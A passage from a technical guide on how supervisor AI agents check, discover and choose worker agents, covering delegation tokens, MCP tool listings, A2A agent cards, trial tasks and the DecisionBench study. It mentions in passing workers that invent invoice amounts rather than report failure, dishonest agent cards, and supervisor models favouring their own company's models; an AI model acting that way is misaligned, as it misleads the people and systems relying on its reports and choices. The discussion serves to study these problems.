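- what B can pass on to a worker of its own

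Tight limits can also block legitimate requests and burden users, and the same paper recommends measuring both alongside prevented attacks. Hassan's proposal can cause such refusals because, by default, it uses the HTTP method to sort web requests into reads, repeatable writes and consequential actions, and treats every POST request as consequential. In a survey of one catalogue of telecoms services, 57 of the 138 POST operations had names suggesting that they only read or checked something, yet a read-only worker would be refused all 57.

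An assignment can still be wrong when the worker's authority exactly matches the subtask. Suppose an employee who can only read invoices asks the supervisor to change one, and the supervisor delegates the change to B. B passes the check and makes the change, so the employee has altered the accounts without permission. Security researchers call B a "confused deputy". Bucci and colleagues give an older example in which Alice can read a log file but not change it. She runs a program that acts with Bob's permissions and tells it to write its output to the log, and the program overwrites the billing records there.

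To prevent this, the supervisor needs a second comparison. If S is the authority that the supervisor received from the person who requested the job, then

R ⊆ P ⊆ S.

The employee's S contains only "read invoices", so a correction fails however much authority B has from elsewhere.

### Handovers that can only narrow authority

The rule P ⊆ S has to hold at every handover, because B may delegate part of its work to another worker, which may do the same. In 2026, several people submitted proposals for enforcing the rule to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet.

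Niyikiza's proposal uses a signed token, a digital pass that lists the tools an agent may call and the inputs it may give them. A trusted issuer, such as a company's login server, signs the first token. The supervisor can then create a narrower token for its worker and sign it without contacting the issuer. When the worker calls a tool, it presents the whole chain of tokens and proves that it holds the key for the last one. Software in front of the tool checks every link and rejects the call if any token allows more than its parent. Writing C for the set of calls that a token allows, the rule is

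C(child) ⊆ C(parent).

In one example, the first token allows an agent to read two quarterly reports and search an index for an hour. The token made from it allows only one of the reports, for half an hour, with no searching.

Hassan applies the same idea between companies. In the example, a person asks an assistant to rent a car, and the assistant uses another company's booking agent. The person's delegation lets the assistant read bookings, create them and authorise payment. The assistant removes the permission to authorise payment before passing the delegation on, and makes the new delegation expire an hour earlier. Each handover must also keep any conditions at least as strict as before.

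A chain can also carry a write budget, which would limit B and any workers of its own to 40 updates in total. The verifier lowers the count when it admits a request, so a write that fails afterwards still counts. That would stop an endless loop of retries, but it could also leave the last invoice uncorrected after one network error. Each verifier keeps its own count, so a chain presented to three verifiers that don't share records could use its full budget three times.

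*Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) addresses that weakness with one shared record. A supervisor with $2,500 that gives a worker $1,000 has $1,500 left for everyone else. Comparing permissions in this design has three possible results: the new permission is no broader, it is broader, or the verifier can't determine which. The design treats an undecided comparison as a refusal, which is also the safe choice for a supervisor's own check.

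Narrowing a worker's token leaves the supervisor's token unchanged and still valid. In June 2026, Neil, a reviewer on the mailing list for OAuth (the common standard for letting an app act on a user's account), raised this problem about Niyikiza's draft and asked what would stop a worker from presenting a parent token to an agent higher up. Hassan acknowledges that parent credentials also remain valid in Hassan's design, and offers no fix. Short token lifetimes reduce the exposure.

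Bucci and colleagues argue that forbidding workers to delegate further is a poor alternative. A worker can get around the ban by sharing its credentials or by forwarding another agent's requests as its own, and both hide who did what. It is better to let the worker openly delegate a narrower permission, although it may still choose an unsuitable agent. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent may be able and authorised to do a task but not know enough to judge other agents. They suggest that an outside verifier approve the transfer in such cases.

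Existing designs differ on whether the subset rule should always apply. *Delegated Authority Evaluations* (Zagidulin and Caballero, 2026) compares them in work for the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), an industry group that also hosts the report by Bucci and colleagues. Two of the designs, zCaps and UCANs, enforce the subset rule at every handover. AAuth, a draft protocol written for agents, lets a parent agent restrict its sub-agents but deliberately drops the rule when one independent agent calls another. Instead, a server judges each of those calls against the purpose of the whole job. This helps when a later agent legitimately needs something the first one never had, but it requires a trusted server that is always available. For a supervisor and workers inside one company, the subset rule is probably enough, and it is much easier to test.

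None of these proposals is a finished standard. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and a draft lapses after six months unless its author updates it. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), itself an Internet-Draft, counts several dozen individual drafts on agent identity or delegation. One that has gone further is by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, which explains how to apply existing standards to agents and defines no new protocol. As of 5 December 2026, the documents stand as follows:

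| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| Niyikiza | Individual Internet-Draft, version 01, 15 June 2026; expires 17 December 2026 |
| Hassan | Individual Internet-Draft, version 01, September 2026; expires 6 March 2027 |
| Schrock | Individual Internet-Draft, version 06, 9 September 2026, intended as "Experimental"; expires 13 March 2027 |
| Kasselman and colleagues | Adopted by the IETF's WIMSE working group, whose own draft has replaced it |
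| Zagidulin and Caballero | DIF working group consensus draft, version 1.0-rc1, 17 November 2026; awaiting approval by the steering committee |
| Bucci and colleagues | DIF editor's draft, version 0.1, marked "Pre-Draft" |

A developer can run the set comparison without waiting for any of them. Both DIF reports describe checking at the time of delegation as an optimisation that avoids handing out work that will fail later. The software guarding the resource, in this case the database's access control, makes the final decision. It has to run outside the language model so that a confused or manipulated worker can't bypass it.

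### What the comparison can miss

Requirements often emerge during the work. B might find that the twentieth invoice is in euros and that the exchange rates are in a table it can't read. The original check was correct, but its list of requirements was incomplete. Bucci and colleagues argue that this is normal because agents decide how to do a task while doing it. B should stop and report the gap, and the supervisor can then run the same check on the new requirement.

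Granting more permissions at the start to avoid such interruptions brings back the problem of excess authority. Bucci and colleagues give the example of an agent that pays bills the day before they are due. It needs permission to move money, but if that permission is broad, it could also put the money into a risky investment. They suggest asking the user only at planned points or before especially risky actions. For the invoices, a supervisor might grant read access to the exchange rates without asking anyone, but check with a person before allowing updates to another table.

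A single list can also be too strict, since several sets of tools may do the same job. A worker without a database tool might be able to upload the corrections through the company's accounting program. The supervisor can write one list for each method, R₁, R₂ and so on, and accept a worker that satisfies at least one of them. Records of successful runs can help show which tools a job depends on.

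The comparison doesn't measure competence. C would pass if it had B's tool and permissions, even with the same small model. A worker that corrects an invoice properly 98 times in 100 would get the same result as one that does so 60 times in 100.

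## Looking up the tools and skills a worker declares

The supervisor's software has to find out which tools and skills a worker has before it can compare them with a subtask. It may have up to five places to look, which the table lists from most to least exact.

| Source | What the software can learn about worker A | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The configuration that started A | Its model, its tools and the account it uses | Changes since A started, and the database's own access rules |
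| A live tool listing | The tools a server offers at that moment, with their inputs | Almost everything about the agent that uses the tools |
| A published agent card | Broad skills, described in prose, and how to contact A | Individual tools and permissions |
| A registry | A copy of the card | The same, plus any change since the registry made its copy |
| One line in the supervisor's prompt | "Handles invoice data" | Nearly everything |

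A team that runs its own workers should consult the configuration first, then the database's access rules. A live listing is still a useful second check, because a server may have removed a tool after the worker started. For another company's worker, the supervisor usually has to start with the card, since the configuration is private.

### Getting a live tool listing

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. A program called an MCP server offers the tools, and client software on the agent's side requests them. For the invoices, the server would handle the agent's access to the company's database.

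Older guides to MCP begin by describing a handshake. Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2025) describes a version in which the client sent an "initialize" request, the server replied, and the client confirmed, so that both would use the same protocol version and agreed features. According to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the version of 28 July 2026 dropped the handshake so that any copy of a server can answer any request without information from earlier requests.

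The exchange now works like this:

1. The client can send `server/discover`. The server returns the protocol versions it supports, the kinds of features it has, and sometimes a short text on how to use it. Servers must support this request, but clients can skip it.
2. The client sends `tools/list`. Like every request, this one includes a protocol version. If the server doesn't support that version, it returns an error with the versions it does support, and the client can try again.
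3. The server returns its tools, over several pages if the list is long. It also gives the list a lifetime, such as 300,000 milliseconds (five minutes).
4. The client can send `subscriptions/listen` to ask for a notice whenever the tools change. The server confirms which notices it will send.
5. When a tool appears or disappears, the server sends a notice. The notice doesn't include the new list, so the client has to send `tools/list` again.

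The lifetime and the notice serve similar purposes. Model Context Protocol's *TTL for list results*, the proposal that added lifetimes, explains that a notice takes effect immediately but suits long-lived connections, while a lifetime also works for clients that connect briefly.

Developers will probably encounter both versions of the exchange for some time. According to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, the official TypeScript client still performs the old handshake by default.

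### What the listing reveals about the worker

An entry in the list for the invoice database might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "update_invoice",
  "description": "Change the amount on one invoice.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "invoice_id": {"type": "string"},
      "new_amount": {"type": "number"}
    },
    "required": ["invoice_id", "new_amount"]
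  }
}
```

This is much more exact than "handles invoice data". Code can translate the entry into the pair "database, update invoices" and compare it with the subtask's requirements.

However, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a server to vary the list according to the caller's authorisation, for example by returning only the tools the caller has permission to use. If the supervisor requests the list with its own login, it may see `update_invoice` because it can change invoices, even though A can't. The request therefore has to use A's credentials. It is safest for the software that runs A to make the request and pass the result to the supervisor, so that the supervisor never holds those credentials.

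Even then, the list may include tools that A can't use, because servers don't have to filter it by authorisation. A server could show `update_invoice` to every caller and reject A's request only when A tries to save an amount. A missing tool is therefore stronger evidence that A can't use it than a listed tool is that A can. The entry also doesn't show which of the 12,000 invoices A may change, since the input is just an invoice number.

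The listing describes only a server, not the whole agent that uses it. Agent A may use several servers, so its full set of tools combines their lists, minus any tools its developer has withheld. The lists don't include A's model, instructions or remaining budget. A much weaker agent using the same account would get identical lists.

Combining lists can also produce duplicate names. Two servers might each offer a tool called `search`, one for the web and one for invoices. The Model Context Protocol specification suggests adding a server identifier to the tool's name, as in `invoices.search`. It warns against using the server's self-reported name as the identifier, because two servers may report the same name.

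Tools can have annotations, which are optional notes on how a tool behaves. Under the specification, clients should not trust annotations unless they trust the server, so they can't rely on an untrusted server's annotations to tell which tools only read data and which can change it.

### Agent cards

MCP connects an agent to its tools, while the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol lets one agent delegate to another, including agents from different companies. Google published A2A in April 2025, and version 1.0 dates from 12 March 2026, according to Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*. A2A assumes that the supervisor can't see the worker's tools, memory, model or plans. Instead, the supervisor gets an agent card, a machine-readable profile that the worker publishes about itself.

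To fetch a card, the supervisor's software needs only the worker's web domain. It requests the file at `/.well-known/agent-card.json`, and the server returns the card. A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* sets out the fields. These matter most to a supervisor:

- `name`, `description` and `version` identify the agent.
- `supportedInterfaces` lists the addresses and message formats it accepts, in order of preference.
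- `capabilities` covers optional protocol features, such as sending updates while a task runs. The word is misleading here, because the field contains nothing about the work the agent can do.
- `defaultInputModes` and `defaultOutputModes` give the types of file or text it takes and returns.
- `securitySchemes` explains how a caller logs in to the agent. This is easy to confuse with the agent's own permissions, such as write access to a database, which have no field.
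- `skills` describes the kinds of work it does.

Each skill must have an identifier, a name, a description and some tags. It can also have example requests and its own input and output types. The specification's sample card describes a route planner. One of the planner's skills is calculating driving routes using live traffic, road closures and preferences such as avoiding tolls, and one example request is for a toll-free route to San Francisco airport. A supervisor could tell from this card that the planner suits a delivery route, but not how often its routes are good.

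The specification calls skills "largely a descriptive concept" but also says they are things the agent is "likely to succeed at", without defining "likely". It is stricter about protocol features. If a supervisor requests live updates from an agent whose card doesn't offer them, the agent must return a particular error. There is no equivalent check that an agent can perform its listed skills. Ghumare describes the example requests as "closer to product copy than to documentation", because other agents read them when deciding where to send work.

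A skill also differs from a tool in how a supervisor uses it. With MCP, the client calls `update_invoice` by name and supplies the inputs. An A2A request has no standard field for choosing a skill. The supervisor sends a message, usually in ordinary language, and the worker decides how to handle it. Atlassian's *Agent skills* (2026), the guide to its Rovo agent's card, describes MCP tools as single operations and A2A skills as broader categories of task. A supervisor therefore can't reliably convert a skill into the pairs of tools and actions it needs for the comparison.

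Some agents have a second, extended card for callers who log in, and the public card shows whether one exists. To fetch it, the supervisor authenticates by one of the listed methods and calls `GetExtendedAgentCard`. The extended card can include extra skills and can vary with the caller's level of access. The supervisor should use it in place of the public card until its session ends or the card's version changes.

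An extended card can be useful when a company wants to hide its internal skills from strangers. But it uses the same fields as the public card, so it also has no standard place for success rates or database permissions. It may not even add information. Vectara's *A2A Protocol*, which documents that company's agents, states that the extended card is identical to the public one.

A card can also have a digital signature, which lets the supervisor verify who published it and that nobody has changed it since. The publisher's claims may still be wrong or untested.

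### A card for worker A

Worker A's developer could publish this card:

```json
{
  "name": "Worker A",
  "description": "Handles invoice data.",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
    "url": "https://worker-a.example.com/a2a",
    "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0"
  }],
  "capabilities": {"extendedAgentCard": false},
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
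  "skills": [{
    "id": "invoice-corrections",
    "name": "Invoice corrections",
    "description": "Finds wrong invoice amounts and corrects them.",
    "tags": ["invoices", "database"],
    "examples": ["Correct the amounts on these 40 invoices."]
  }]
}
```

The card has every required field, and the developer may have written it in good faith. The developer used "corrects them" to mean that A works out the right amounts, but a supervisor would reasonably take it to mean that A saves them.

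| What the supervisor needs to know | What the card contains | The real position |
|---|---|---|
| Can A change an invoice? | "Corrects them" | No, its account is read-only |
| Which tools does A have? | The tag "database" | One database tool |
| How often does A get an amount right? | Nothing | Nobody has measured it |
| How many invoices can A handle at once? | An example with 40 | It depends on A's budget and context window |
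| Is the database working now? | Nothing | It may be down |

The developer could fix the most serious part of this problem with one sentence: "Works out the correct amounts but cannot save them." A supervisor's model could read that and assign the task of saving them to B. Ordinary code couldn't use the sentence as easily, because developers word things differently.

A2A's extensions are a more promising option for code. A card can list extensions to add functions or data that the standard doesn't cover, and each can have its own parameters. A company could define one that gives a worker's permissions as pairs, such as "database, read invoices", and its success rate on a named test. This would work well inside the company, but an outside supervisor would ignore the extension unless its developer had added support for it.

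### What happened to QuerySkill

No card can list everything an agent might be able to do. A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol*, the introduction to the project's code, includes as future work a plan to "investigate" a `QuerySkill()` method for checking "unsupported or unanticipated skills" while agents are running.

Version 1.0 does not include QuerySkill. The specification defines 11 core operations, mostly for sending messages and following tasks, and none checks a skill. A2A Project's *A2A protocol roadmap* (2026), last updated two days before the date Ghumare gives for version 1.0, doesn't list QuerySkill among the plans for the following months, so the proposal seems to have stalled at the idea stage.

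A supervisor can still ask A in an ordinary message whether it can save changes to an invoice. But A's model would write the answer, and the protocol doesn't require it to check A's permissions first.

### What the supervisor's model gets to read

The supervisor's software may have a full list of a worker's tools while its model has almost no information about them, because the model can use only the text that developers include in its context.

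In Microsoft's travel example, the supervisor's model receives the travel agent as a function with a name, a description and a text input, but no list of the agent's tools. OpenAI's developer kit does the same when one agent serves as another's tool. In Anthropic's kit, the developer lists a worker's tools in one field and describes in another when to use the worker. The main model chooses a worker mostly by that description.

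Google Cloud's *AgentCard* is closer to A2A's but shorter. It keeps the name, description, interfaces, version and skills, and drops the fields for protocol features, login methods and signatures. None of the fields it keeps lists the worker's tools.

Developers write these descriptions by hand, so anyone who changes A's tools or permissions has to remember to update its description too. Permissions are easy to mention, as MS-Eval's instructions about its read-only workers show.

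Generating part of the description from the configuration and the access rules would be safer. The line for A might then read, "Handles invoice data. Database: read only." With three workers, this adds only a few words to the prompt. With several hundred, full lists of tools could take up much of the model's context window, so the software can run the comparison first and show the model only the workers that pass. The model then makes the choices that code can't, such as which worker's description best fits an unusual invoice.

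### Finding a worker in a large pool

A supervisor with hundreds of possible workers needs a way to search them. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* recommends that large companies and public marketplaces use registries. Workers submit their cards to the registry, and supervisors search it by skill, tag or provider.

A2A doesn't define a standard way to query a registry, so a supervisor written for one registry may need new code to query another. Registries can also show different agent cards to different callers, so a supervisor whose login doesn't let it see the right card might wrongly conclude that no suitable worker exists.

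Searching by exact words is simple but often misses good matches. IETF's *Agent Discovery Profile*, a draft from May 2026, points out that requests often arrive in natural language, while agents use many different names for their abilities. A search for "invoice" would miss a worker whose card only mentions "accounts payable".

Matching by meaning can find that worker. A model converts the request and each skill description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The search then ranks the skills by how closely their embeddings match the request's. A common measure is cosine similarity. For a request q and a skill s, it is

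cos(q, s) = (q · s) / (‖q‖ ‖s‖),

where q · s multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results, and ‖q‖ and ‖s‖ are the lengths of the two lists as vectors. A higher value means a closer match.

For the 40 corrections, this search would rank both A and B highly because both work with invoices. Whether an account can write to the database may change only a word or two of the worker's description, or none. The search can even rank the wrong worker higher, because "cannot change invoices" shares most of its words with "change invoices" and many embeddings handle negation poorly. Searching by meaning is therefore useful for finding candidates but unreliable for checking their permissions.

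Finding the right worker also gets harder as the pool grows, because more workers could outrank it. Suppose only one worker is right, and each of the others independently has a 1% chance of scoring higher. In a pool of N workers, the right one comes first with probability 0.99^(N−1). The table also gives its chance of ranking in the top five or top 20.

| Workers in the pool | Right worker is first | In the first five | In the first 20 |
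|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | Over 99% | 100% |
| 100 | 37% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 1,000 | Under 0.01% | 3% | Over 99% |

These calculations use an invented error rate, and a real registry could do much better or worse, partly because its errors are unlikely to be independent. If 50 workers have nearly the same description as the right one, a search that ranks one of them too high will probably do the same for many of the others. But the calculations show why a search that works well in a demonstration with ten workers may fail with a thousand, and why a supervisor shouldn't just take the first result.

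A longer shortlist is an easy remedy if code can check it. The supervisor could retrieve 20 candidates by meaning, use code to remove those that lack the required tools or permissions, and let its model choose among the rest. When an outside worker's card doesn't list its tools, the code has little to check, and the supervisor has to rely on descriptions or tests.

### When the declared information is wrong

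Stale information is probably the easiest of these failures to prevent. Suppose a supervisor requests worker A's tool list at 9:00 and keeps it for five minutes. If A loses write access at 9:01, the supervisor could go on using the old list until 9:05. Delays add up when there are several copies. If a registry updates its cards once a day and a supervisor keeps each search result for an hour, a change to a card could take up to 25 hours to reach the supervisor.

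Change notices are faster, but only if the client acts on them. In *MCP*, a thread on the Cursor code editor's forum, users discuss a client that didn't request the new list after a notice. One user mentions the same problem in Claude Code and suggests that part of the cause is the specification, which lacks an explicit instruction for clients to fetch the list again. A developer can test a client by removing a tool during a session and checking whether the client sends another `tools/list` request.

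A supervisor can check a stored agent card for changes and still keep an outdated one. When the card expires, the supervisor can ask the server whether it has changed before downloading it again. The server checks by comparing a short label called an ETag, which the A2A Project specification allows it to derive from either the card's version number or its whole content. If the server uses the version number and the developer removes a skill without changing that number, the server will report that the old card is still current. An ETag derived from the content avoids this mistake.

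Even up-to-date information doesn't help if a skill's name is too vague. "Invoice corrections" could mean finding errors, working out new amounts, saving them, or all three. For its own workers, a team can divide the skill into those three parts and record which tools and permissions each part needs. A's card would list only the first two, so the supervisor would have a reason to give the saving to another worker. For an outside worker, the supervisor can look at the example requests, but an example such as "Correct the amounts on these 40 invoices" is no clearer than the skill's name.

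A tool may be unavailable even if its entry is current and precise. The database may be down, A's login may have expired, or the server may list tools that A has no permission to use. MCP servers report such problems only when the agent calls the tool. To find out earlier, a supervisor can have the worker make a harmless call just before the assignment, such as reading one invoice. That would catch an outage or an expired login, but not A's missing write access, because A can read invoices without it.

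## Testing the declared capabilities and choosing a worker

According to its card, Worker A "corrects" invoice amounts, but its account can't save changes. A card is only a claim by its publisher, who may have misjudged the worker, described it loosely or lied.

A digital signature confirms a card's publisher and wording but not its truth, as Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) point out in *We Have All the Cards*. If A's developer signed the card, the supervisor could be sure only that the misleading word "corrects" came from that developer. A supervisor's model also reads the card before it has any experience of the worker, so a dishonest card can lead it to choose badly. Public cards are still rare, and the researchers found only 310 when they checked 36.1 million internet domains.

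Even descriptions written in good faith often predict performance poorly. For *AgentSearchBench*, Wu, Mammadli and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 10,000 real agents from public marketplaces and ran 20 likely candidates on each of 2,952 tasks. They then tested how well search methods found the agents that had succeeded. The best method searched by description, and about 38% of the agents in its top five results had completed the task. The true share may be higher, because agents that weren't run on a task probably counted as failures.

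They also gave ranking models 20 agents that had done well and asked the models to list the best first. For the top five places, a random order scored 51 and the best model scored about 65, where 100 is a perfect order. Descriptions are therefore worth reading, but a supervisor needs other evidence to choose between similar workers.

### Trial tasks

A trial gives the most direct evidence. For the invoices, the developer copies the database with its access rules and gives each worker 20 invoices whose correct amounts a person has already worked out. Code then compares the entries in the copy with those amounts. A's missing permission shows up when it first tries to save, and the trial also measures how often each worker gets an amount wrong. Leaving out the bill for one invoice helps show whether a worker reports that it couldn't correct that entry, as it should, or invents an amount. A worker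 that invents an amount in the trial will probably do the same on the real job.

Twenty invoices are enough to rule out a bad worker but not to rank two good ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each worker needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials. For workers that succeed 98% and 60% of the time, n is about 14. For 98% and 95%, it is about 580. Unfortunately, that smaller difference still matters. It cuts the chance of completing all 40 invoices without a mistake from 45% to 13%.

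Trials without known answers seem to add much less. Wu and colleagues had a language model write trial requests for 100 broadly described tasks, ran the candidate agents on them, and gave the responses to four ranking models. The ranking score for the top five places rose by 0.4% to 1.6% for three of the models and fell by 2.7% for GPT-5.2. These changes are small, although the paper's abstract calls the improvement substantial. The trials may have helped little because the ranking models had to judge the responses without an answer key. Trials also helped more when the agents' responses differed, so a developer should drop any trial invoice that every worker gets right.

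### A capability fingerprint

Testing every worker on every new kind of subtask would be slow, so *Competence-Aware Orchestration for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tests each model once and reuses the results. Each model answers 48 short problems, or probes, with 12 in each of four domains, ordered from easy to hard within each domain. The model gets a 1 for each correct answer and a 0 for each wrong one. The resulting grid of four rows and 12 columns is the model's capability fingerprint.

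The method then adapts the fingerprint to the request:

1. A small model turns the request into an embedding, and software compares it with an embedding for each domain.
2. The software converts the four similarities into weights that add up to 1.
3. It multiplies each row of the grid by its domain's weight and adds the rows together.

If V₁ to V₄ are the rows and w₁ to w₄ are the weights, the result is

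V′ = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + w₃V₃ + w₄V₄.

Suppose the domains were arithmetic, reading, general knowledge and coding, weighted 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 for the invoice request. If a model answered the sixth probe correctly in every domain except reading, the sixth number in V′ would be 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.7. The list has 12 such numbers, which usually fall as the probes get harder. A trained network combines the list with the request's embedding to estimate the model's chance of success.

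Wang and colleagues use this estimate to decide how many roles one model should play on a request and which roles should exchange messages. They don't use it to choose among workers, but a supervisor could compute V′ for each worker and compare the lists. In their tests, the method raised stronger models' average accuracy from 87.2% to 90.0% and cut their token use by 36%.

Those results come from six benchmarks dating from 2015 to 2021, most of them easy, on subjects such as school arithmetic and short programming problems. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 92.8% on one of the arithmetic sets without help. If two workers pass nearly every probe, their fingerprints will be almost identical, even if they differ greatly on harder work. A developer using the method should therefore write new probes from the company's own jobs, such as bills with credit notes or two currencies.

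A single pass or fail per probe is also a noisy measurement. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, ran 14 models on 294 questions twice with identical settings. Between the two runs, 5.37% of the results changed from correct to incorrect or the reverse. At that rate, two or three of the 48 entries in a fingerprint would change if the developer ran the probes again.

### Records of past work

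A supervisor that has already used a worker can learn from those runs with little extra work, as long as something other than the worker's own report confirmed each result.

*SkillOrchestra* (2026) presents a system that keeps such a record for each worker and skill. It counts successes, α, and failures, β, and estimates the success rate as α/(α + β). If both counts start at 1, a worker with two successes in two attempts gets an estimate of 3/4, or 75%, and a worker with 90 successes in 100 attempts gets 91/102, or 89%. Raw success rates would put the almost untested worker first, at 100%. The system then subtracts a penalty for cost, so it can choose a cheap worker for a subtask that the worker does nearly as well as an expensive one.

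Separate records for each kind of subtask are better than one overall score. *SciOrch* (2026) trained a supervisor to distribute parts of science questions among several models. In three of nine disciplines, the model the supervisor called most often was not the one that did best on whole questions. One explanation in the paper is that a model can be weaker on the whole question but still be the best at reading its figure.

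If the logs don't divide a job into subtasks, a language model can label the steps afterwards. In *Partial Routing*, Arya and Jain (2026) had an expensive model and a cheap one each build the same five web applications alone. An annotating model sorted the 1,055 logged steps into nine kinds of subtask, and a judging model scored both models' work on each kind. The cheap model matched the expensive one on page layout and styling, at 7.2 out of 10, but scored 5.2 to the expensive model's 7.1 on the applications' internal logic. This cost about $30. The judge gave similar scores when the researchers reran it, but they didn't compare its scores with human ones.

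They turn these scores into advice with the formula

D = δ × saving − (1 − δ) × risk,

where "saving" is the share of the cost that delegation would avoid, "risk" averages the typical and the worst drop in quality, and δ determines how much savings count. The supervisor should delegate if D is at least 0.15, do the work itself if D is −0.15 or lower, and otherwise decide case by case. For the applications' internal logic, the saving was 0.77 and the risk 0.34. With δ = 0.10, D is −0.23, so the supervisor keeps the work. With δ = 0.75, D is 0.49, so it delegates.

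A worker's model can change while its name stays the same, so any such record should include the model version, and the count should restart when the version changes.

### Third-party attestation

A supervisor may have no records of another company's worker and no safe way to run a trial. An independent tester could run the trial instead and publish a signed result. This is called attestation, and it differs from a signed card because someone other than the card's publisher vouches for the claim.

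*TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes a system that would test what an agent can do and how secure it is, then store proof of the result on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. The bulkier details would stay on ordinary servers, and anyone could check them against the ledger. The paper also describes an earlier design, ERC 8004, which has separate registries for agents' identities, feedback about them and validation results.

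A ledger can show that nobody changed a test result, but not that the test was good. An attestation that A "passed invoice correction" would be nearly useless if the tester had given A an account with write access. A useful attestation would list the model version, tools, permissions, date, number and type of trials, and number of failures. Goenka and colleagues are proposing their own system, and the proposal is not evidence that supervisors would choose better with it.

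### DecisionBench: does a profile improve the choice?

*DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether supervisors make better choices when they have evidence about their workers. Each of 11 models from seven companies took a turn as supervisor and could send subtasks to any of the other ten, up to ten times per task. The tasks came from three existing benchmarks: GAIA (questions that require tools such as web search), τ-bench (customer service under a company's rules) and BFCL (sequences of function calls).

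They set aside a fifth of the tasks to measure each model on seven skills, such as numerical computation and finding information. The other 425 tasks formed the main test. Each supervisor did all of them under five conditions, which makes 11 × 425 × 5 = 23,375 runs:

- **No profile:** the supervisor saw only the workers' names.
- **Public claims:** it received profiles in advance that a person had compiled from companies' documents and public leaderboards.
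- **Measured, in advance:** it received each worker's strengths and weaknesses, with success rates from the tasks set aside.
- **Judges' summaries:** it received descriptions in advance by two other language models, which had read the logs from those tasks.
- **Measured, on request:** it received nothing in advance but could open any worker's measured profile with a tool.

Supervisors that received profiles in advance could also open the full versions with the same tool.

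The main measure was routing fidelity, the share of delegations that went to the worker with the best measured record on the required skill. A program inferred that skill from the supervisor's earlier steps. With ten possible workers, choosing at random would score about 10%.

| Condition | Delegations scored | Sent to the best worker | Routing fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 339 | 48 | 14.2% |
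| Public claims | 227 | 17 | 7.5% |
| Measured, in advance | 250 | 52 | 20.8% |
| Judges' summaries | 233 | 36 | 15.5% |
| Measured, on request | 122 | 36 | 29.5% |

Providing measured profiles on request doubled routing fidelity, while profiles built from public claims halved it. However, the supervisors' final results hardly changed. The table below gives their average scores and an estimate of the scores they could have achieved by always delegating to the best worker.

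| Benchmark | No profile | Measured, in advance | Measured, on request | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 40.7% | 40.3% | 40.8% | 67.5% |
| τ-bench | 69.5% | 67.2% | 69.4% | 84.8% |
| BFCL | 53.6% | 53.3% | 53.9% | 84.9% |

Profiles on request had an estimated effect of 0.1 percentage points across all three benchmarks (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +1.7). The other three kinds of profile had no detectable effect either.

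Gao and colleagues suggest several reasons. Supervisors rarely delegated, at most 0.41 times per task on average, so even perfect choices would have affected only a small share of the results. The profiles may also have been only partly informative, since the two judges ranked each model's skills in fairly different orders, with an average correlation of 0.54. A description given in advance may also distract the supervisor from opening the full profiles.

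The averages hide large differences between supervisors. On GAIA, Gemini 3 Flash went from 40.6% with no profile to 57.1% with profiles on request, and its routing fidelity rose from 11% to 33%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.6% with no profile, and every kind of profile lowered its score by 4.5 to 6.8 points. The researchers suspect that it was poor at using the profiles to tell the workers apart.

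Some supervisors also favoured models from their own company. GPT-5.5 sent about 19 of its 52 delegations to GPT-5.4, which is 3.65 times the rate expected by chance. The ratio for DeepSeek V4 Pro was 1.85, but that is only five delegations out of 27. Anthropic's models showed no such preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose Google's other model less often than expected by chance. An earlier pilot in *ToolOrchestra* (2025) found a stronger pattern. When told to get the best results at the lowest cost, GPT-5 chose itself or GPT-5-mini in 98% of cases, although two of its four options were Qwen models.

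### How much DecisionBench supports

Supervisors with profiles on request sent 36 scored delegations to the best worker, compared with 48 when they had no profile. Their routing fidelity still rose because their delegations to other workers fell much more, from 291 to 86. The profiles, or the instructions that came with them, seem to have discouraged poor delegations more than they encouraged good ones.

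Those instructions alone could explain part of the drop in delegations. Supervisors in all four profile conditions were told to delegate when a worker had a much higher success rate and not to delegate when the gain didn't justify the cost, but supervisors with no profile weren't told this. This can't explain the difference between supervisors who got measured profiles on request and those who got them in advance, because both groups received the instructions.

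That difference is less certain, though. Profiles on request had a 15-point advantage over no profile and a 9-point advantage over the same profiles in advance. If we treat each delegation as independent, the 95% interval is about 6 to 24 points for the first advantage and about −1 to 18 for the second. The real uncertainty is greater, because a few supervisors made many of the delegations. The 7.5% for public claims is also too close to the 10% for random choice to show that those profiles were worse.

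Routing fidelity is also a narrow measure. The reported delegation rates imply about 930 delegations with no profile and 380 with profiles on request, and only about a third of these delegations were scored. In the four profile conditions, 688 of the 832 scored delegations concerned a single skill, calling tools in the correct format. For most of the sample, then, routing fidelity is close to a measure of how often supervisors picked the best model for that skill. Picking the second-best model counts as a complete miss, even if it was almost as good. Some profiles are also based on very few tasks. Claude Opus 4.7's 82% for following a company's rules comes from 9 successes in 11 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate from 48% to 98%.

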